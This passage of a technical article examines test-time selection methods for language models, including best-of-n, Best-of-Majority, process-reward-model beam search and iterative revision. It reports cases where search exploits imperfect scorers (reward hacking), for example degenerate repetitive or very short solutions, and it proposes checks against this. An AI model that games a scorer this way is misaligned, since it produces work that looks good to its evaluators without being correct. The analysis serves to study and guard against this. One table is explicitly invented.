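Just requiring an answer to occur at least twice produced well over half of the largest gain. The exact threshold mattered little, which is encouraging for teams that cannot tune it. The advantage over majority voting is less certain, because one percentage point is only five problems. On AIME 2024 problems, best-of-n tended to get worse between 100 and 2,000 samples. Best-of-Majority did not fall much over that range, and it beat both other rules from 200 samples on.

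The comparison probably makes best-of-n look worse than it is. The baseline is Best-of-Majority with a threshold of zero, so it appears to score each answer by the average over its solutions, as Best-of-Majority does. Averaging favors rare answers because extreme scores are more likely to survive when there are few solutions to average. Suppose the right answer occurs 300 times with a mean score of 1, 50 different wrong answers occur once each with a mean of 0, and all scores have a standard deviation of 1. The right answer's average is close to 1, but the highest-scoring wrong answer gets about 2.2 and is selected. Ordinary best-of-n selects the solution with the highest individual score, which is about 3.9 for the right answer, so the right answer would usually win.

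Like majority voting, the rule needs final answers that a program can match. It can also discard the right answer on hard questions. If a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, 500 samples contain 2.5 right solutions on average. A threshold of two occurrences keeps the right answer about 71% of the time, but a threshold of eight keeps it less than 1% of the time. Raising the threshold gives more protection against a poor scorer but loses more of the coverage gained from 500 samples. Choosing a threshold therefore requires some labelled questions.

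## Whether the findings hold for step-by-step search

In best-of-n, the scores don't affect which answers the model writes. In step-by-step search, the model writes several versions of part of an answer, a scorer rates them, and the model continues only from the highest-rated ones. This can save a lot of compute, because the model doesn't have to finish answers that have already gone wrong. But the scorer has to judge unfinished work, and its choices determine which candidates exist later. If it has a consistent bias, for instance towards confident wording, every round of selection favors the same flaw.

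### Process reward models and beam search

Step-by-step search usually uses a process reward model, which scores the intermediate steps of a solution. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that a process reward model trained on a public set of human step labels was easy to exploit, even with best-of-n. They suspected this was because the labelled solutions came from GPT-4, while their own generator was a version of PaLM 2.

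They instead had their generator complete the solution several times from each step and used the fraction of correct completions as an estimate of the step's value. If 6 of 16 completions reach the right answer, for example, the estimate is 0.375. The score of a partial solution is therefore a prediction of how likely this generator is to finish it correctly without further guidance.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that several types of process reward model often score plausible but incorrect steps too highly. One reason is that correct steps can outnumber incorrect ones in the training data, because even a wrong solution usually contains many correct steps before its first decisive mistake.

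Beam search is a common way to use these scores. With a budget of 16 and a beam width of 4, the version that Snell and colleagues tested works as follows:

1. The generator writes 16 versions of the first step.
2. The process reward model scores them.
3. The search keeps the four with the highest scores and discards the other 12.
4. The generator writes four different next steps for each of the four, which gives 16 longer partial solutions.
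5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the solutions are complete, for at most 40 rounds.
6. The search adds up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

This beam search generates about as much text as best-of-16, but its 16 finished solutions descend from at most four first steps, and after several rounds they may all descend from one. In a variant called lookahead search, the generator writes a few further steps before the process reward model scores the current one. Unlike other tree searches, plain beam search cannot return to a partial solution it has discarded.

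Suppose only one partial solution can still lead to the right answer, and it has a 95% chance of surviving each round. If the rounds are independent, it survives 5 rounds 77% of the time, 10 rounds 60% of the time, and 40 rounds 13% of the time. In practice, a partial solution that scored well once will usually score well again, which helps if the score was right and does harm if it was wrong. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) shows in theory that noise also becomes more dangerous as reasoning gets longer, because partial solutions that cannot lead to the right answer become more likely to get extremely high scores.

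### How selection pressure accumulates

KL divergence gives one measure of how strongly a search selects. It is the average, over the answers a method returns, of

log(probability that the method returns the answer / probability that the generator writes it)

The divergence is zero if selection changes nothing. If every returned answer were twice as likely as before, it would be log 2, or 0.69. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at quantile u of the scores by n · u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the returned answers gives log n − (n − 1)/n, the bound in the section on the upper tail. Ties between scores can only make the divergence smaller.

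For best-of-4, the bound is 1.386 − 0.75, or 0.636. Suppose a solution has five steps and the search picks the best of four versions of each step before going on. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) lists this procedure, block-level best-of-n, among the common uses of process reward models. The probability of a solution is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the logarithms add. Five choices can therefore shift the distribution by up to 5 × 0.636, or 3.18. A single best-of-64 choice has almost the same bound, 3.17, but requires 64 complete solutions, or 320 steps, while the five choices require 20.

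The bound limits how far selection can move the distribution of answers, but it doesn't measure harm, since a perfect scorer can shift the distribution as far as a biased one. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* argues that the same is true of distance in general, because a large shift may lead to answers that the scorer judges accurately and a small one may favor a flaw that was already common.

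Two procedures with the same bound can also differ greatly in which answers they find. Suppose the generator writes a particular solution once in 10,000 attempts, and the scorer always ranks it first, including at every step. The table shows how often each procedure returns that solution.

| Why the solution is rare | Single sample | Best-of-64 | Five best-of-4 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of its five steps is somewhat unlikely (16%) | 0.01% | 0.64% | 3.1% |
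| One step is very unlikely, and the others are certain | 0.01% | 0.64% | 0.04% |

If a solution is rare because each step is somewhat unlikely, step-by-step search finds it about five times as often as best-of-64 while generating a sixteenth as much text. If only one step is unlikely, best-of-64 finds the solution 16 times as often. The calculation is the same whether the solution is excellent or just exploits the scorer. It also weakens an earlier argument that small budgets are safe, since 20 short draws can make some rare flaws hundreds of times more likely.

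### When search beats best-of-n

Snell and colleagues compared the methods on 500 MATH problems with budgets of up to 256 solutions. Beam search clearly beat best-of-n at small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and it often ended up worse. Lookahead search generally did worse than the other methods at the same budget, although looking ahead should make the scores more accurate. Some searches produced repetitive steps with little content, and others produced solutions of only one or two steps, which suggests the searches were exploiting the scorer.

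The results also depended on problem difficulty. The researchers divided the problems into five groups by how often the generator solved them in 2,048 attempts. In the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew, while best-of-n did not. Beam search was consistently better than best-of-n in the next two groups, and no method made much progress in the hardest. The table above suggests that this may be because search can make a rare correct solution to a hard problem much more likely, but has less to gain when correct solutions are already common, and stronger selection can still amplify the scorer's errors.

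Choosing the method by each problem's difficulty came close to the accuracy of best-of-64 with only 16 solutions per problem. With few solutions per problem, this worked almost as well when the researchers estimated difficulty from the process reward model's scores, without labels. However, they still needed labelled problems to learn which method suited each level of difficulty, and they did not count the compute used for the 2,048 attempts per problem behind the difficulty estimates.

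*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found a similar crossover with other models. Guided search beat repeated sampling on GSM8K and MATH at small sample sizes, but it improved more slowly as the sample size grew and eventually fell behind. In one comparison it was about 20% behind at 32 samples, though that comparison used an outcome value model as the scorer, not a process reward model. Generating more candidates for the search to choose from did not help and sometimes lowered performance.

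The evidence from other tasks is weaker. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model for mathematics, on data analysis. As the beam search budget grew, accuracy fell from 33.56% to 30.89%, then rose to 32.44%. The paper, which presents a competing scorer, attributes the fall to reward hacking. But all three figures are multiples of 1/450, so the test probably had 450 attempts. The initial fall would then be 12 attempts, which could easily be chance. Accuracy also fell in ordinary best-of-n, from 31.33% with 8 samples to 29.11% with 16, so if there is a real problem, it is not specific to search.

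Joo and Klabjan propose a remedy similar to the pessimistic rules for best-of-n. Their maximin search allows for plausible errors in the scores, which reduces the influence of any single extreme score and keeps promising alternatives in the search when the scores are noisy. They report that, without further training, it improved search guided by process reward models by 17% to 35% on average and beat the other methods in 14 of 16 settings.

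These studies suggest that process reward models can fail under search and that the risk grows with the budget. None of the studies tests a broad set of scorers on the same searches, so they don't provide a failure rate comparable to the one Gui and colleagues measured for best-of-n.

### Forecasting which beginning is worth more samples

A search can avoid scoring unfinished work by judging a beginning from complete answers that start with it. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, do this in four steps:

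1. The generator writes several beginnings, each 100 tokens long, and completes each of them many times. A reward model scores the complete answers.
2. For each beginning, the method fits the upper tail of a normal distribution to the highest tenth of the scores. This gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ.
3. It forecasts the top score of N completions as μ + σ · m(N), where m(N) is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws.
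4. It spends the rest of the budget on the beginning with the highest forecast, then returns the highest-scoring answer found so far.

The forecast assumes that the highest scores follow a normal curve, even if the rest do not. Li and colleagues checked this with 5,000 scores for each of two beginnings and found a close fit, and nine further examples looked similar. But with a total budget of 1,000 answers, the search completes 8 beginnings only 65 times each, so it has to estimate each tail from six or seven scores.

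With a small Llama model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the method achieved a total reward-model score of 120.2, compared with 92.9 for best-of-1,000, a gain of about 0.9 points per problem. The experiment treats the reward model as the standard to maximise, so this gain does not measure correctness. Li and colleagues leave errors in the reward model to future work.

Those errors could easily make the method choose the wrong beginning, because a large σ raises the forecast whether it comes from differences in quality or from noise. Suppose the scores for beginning A have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, all of it due to real differences in quality. The scores for beginning B have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but quality accounts for only a quarter of the variance. For 1,000 completions, m(N) is 3.24, so the forecasts are 2.62 for A and 3.24 for B, and the method would spend the remaining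 budget on B. The winner's-curse formula from the section on noise gives the selected answer an expected quality of 2.62 for A but only 0.81 for B, because the reward model judges B's answers less accurately.

### Revising the same output repeatedly

Search can also work on finished answers, by having a model revise its previous attempt. Snell and colleagues trained a model to do this and found that it changed about 38% of right answers back to wrong ones in the next revision. Its training examples contained only wrong attempts to correct, so it had not learned to leave right answers alone. The researchers therefore kept every version and chose among them with a scorer or a majority vote. With this selection step, a sequence of revisions was slightly more accurate than the same number of independent answers.

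In a self-improvement loop, each selected version becomes the starting point for the next round. Hu and Tang measured the effect of also reusing the same test questions in every round. After about 20 rounds of their instruction-rewriting loops, described earlier, the score on 16 test questions was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on new questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. In one setting with 16 questions, the score rose by 12.5 points while accuracy on new questions did not improve.

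The answer keys in this study were correct, so the overstatement came from repeated selection on a small test. A learned scorer could add lasting errors of its own. The overstatement does not simply add up from round to round. With 16 questions, versions that the loop accepted in the first round overstated their gain by an average of 9.1 points, versus 5.2 for later versions that replaced an already selected one. This may be because a version kept partly by luck has an inflated score, which is harder to beat.

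Hu and Tang recommend scoring the starting version and the current one on questions the loop has never used for selection. Doing this with 64 questions removed the average bias and reduced the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the loop used. Stricter rules for accepting a new version did not reliably improve the final result.

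### Evidence from image generation

Image generators allow a more direct test of whether a scorer can judge unfinished work. Some generate an image patch by patch from the top left corner, so a partial image reveals little about the rest. Others begin with tokens that roughly describe the whole image and then add detail. *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (Gao, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared one generator of each kind, matched for architecture, data and training compute. Best-of-n helped both about equally. Beam search helped the coarse-to-fine generator much more than the patch-by-patch one, for which the gains were marginal and best-of-n was the better use of compute. Text may cause similar problems, since the opening steps of a solution can look fine but reveal little about how it will end.

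Gao and colleagues also ran beam search with eight different scorers and evaluated the images on each scorer's measure. All eight gave better results than using no search, but each scorer's search did best on that scorer's own measure. An ensemble of the eight usually came second on individual measures and had the best average rank. If they had judged each search only by the score it maximised, every scorer would have looked like the best choice. They also observed that search with enough compute exploits the scorer's weaknesses.

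*Keystone* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image over many steps. At each step, the model can produce a blurry preview of the finished image. The researchers measured how often a scorer ranked the matching image higher in pairs where only one image matched the prompt. The table compares scorers' accuracy on previews from step 8 of 40 with their accuracy on finished images. Guessing would give 50%. The Keystone score comes from asking Jev, the decision model mentioned earlier, separate questions about the objects in the image.

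| Scorer | Counting, preview | Counting, finished | Position, preview | Position, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keystone score | 86% | 93% | 87% | 97% |
| VQAScore | 74% | 82% | 57% | 79% |
| HPSv2.1 | 66% | 77% | 52% | 52% |
| ImageReward | 52% | 72% | 57% | 66% |

ImageReward can often identify which finished image has the right number of objects, but it performs close to chance on previews. A test on finished images would therefore not show that ImageReward is almost useless for deciding which images to discard early.

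Early selection works well when the scorer can judge previews of unfinished images. Fan and colleagues started eight images, kept four after step 8 and two after step 16, and chose between the two finished images. With the Keystone score, this method satisfied 82% of prompts, compared with 79% for best-of-4 with the same score, and used 10% less generator compute. Their evidence suggests that scoring unfinished work can be useful, but that a scorer's accuracy on finished work is a poor guide to how well it will score unfinished work.

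### Which checks carry over

A team with an answer key can still run the kind of labelled pilot described earlier, and should compare its search with best-of-n at equal compute. One labelled pool of best-of-n answers covers every smaller budget, but the team has to run the search separately for each budget because a larger budget changes which partial solutions survive. The candidates at a budget of 16 are therefore not a random subset of those at 64.

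Checks based on agreement or on the distribution of scores are less reliable in step-by-step search because the finished candidates are no longer independent. If 16 solutions share the same first step and that step contains a mistake, they may all reach the same wrong answer. Majority voting would then select that answer with high confidence, and discarding rare answers, as the Best-of-Majority rule does, would not remove it.

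Rank accuracy is still useful if the team measures it on the comparisons the search makes. The label for a partial solution is the share of its completions that reach the right answer. Fan and colleagues did something similar for images. They varied the random noise at a single step to see how much that step affected the outcome, then measured how well each scorer ranked the previews at different steps. They learned from these measurements where to branch and when to select.

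A pilot study on text could, for example, take 100 questions and sample four partial solutions that the search kept and four that it discarded at each of three depths. The generator would then complete each partial solution 16 times without guidance. This requires 38,400 completions but only 100 expert answers. The next table gives invented results.

| Depth | Kept solutions completed correctly | Discarded solutions completed correctly |
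|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 38% | 29% |
| Step 3 | 47% | 33% |
| Step 6 | 50% | 51% |

If the difference between kept and discarded solutions has a standard deviation of 0.3 across questions, the 95% margin of error on the average difference is about 6 points. The scorer therefore helps at steps 1 and 3, but there is no sign that it helps at step 6. The team could try a search that stops discarding solutions after step 3 and finishes the ones it has.

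The partial solutions have to come from the search itself. Those that reach step 6 have already passed five rounds of selection, so they are likely to include scoring errors that are rare among ordinary samples. The team should also count the questions on which every kept solution fails but a discarded one succeeds, because averages can hide them. In a few of these cases, a kept solution could still have succeeded, since one with a 10% chance of success fails in all 16 completions 19% of the time.

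Judging 38,400 completions would be far too expensive for essays or advice. Even with an answer key, unguided completions don't show what would happen if the search kept selecting at later steps. The pilot therefore also needs complete runs of the search at the planned budget.
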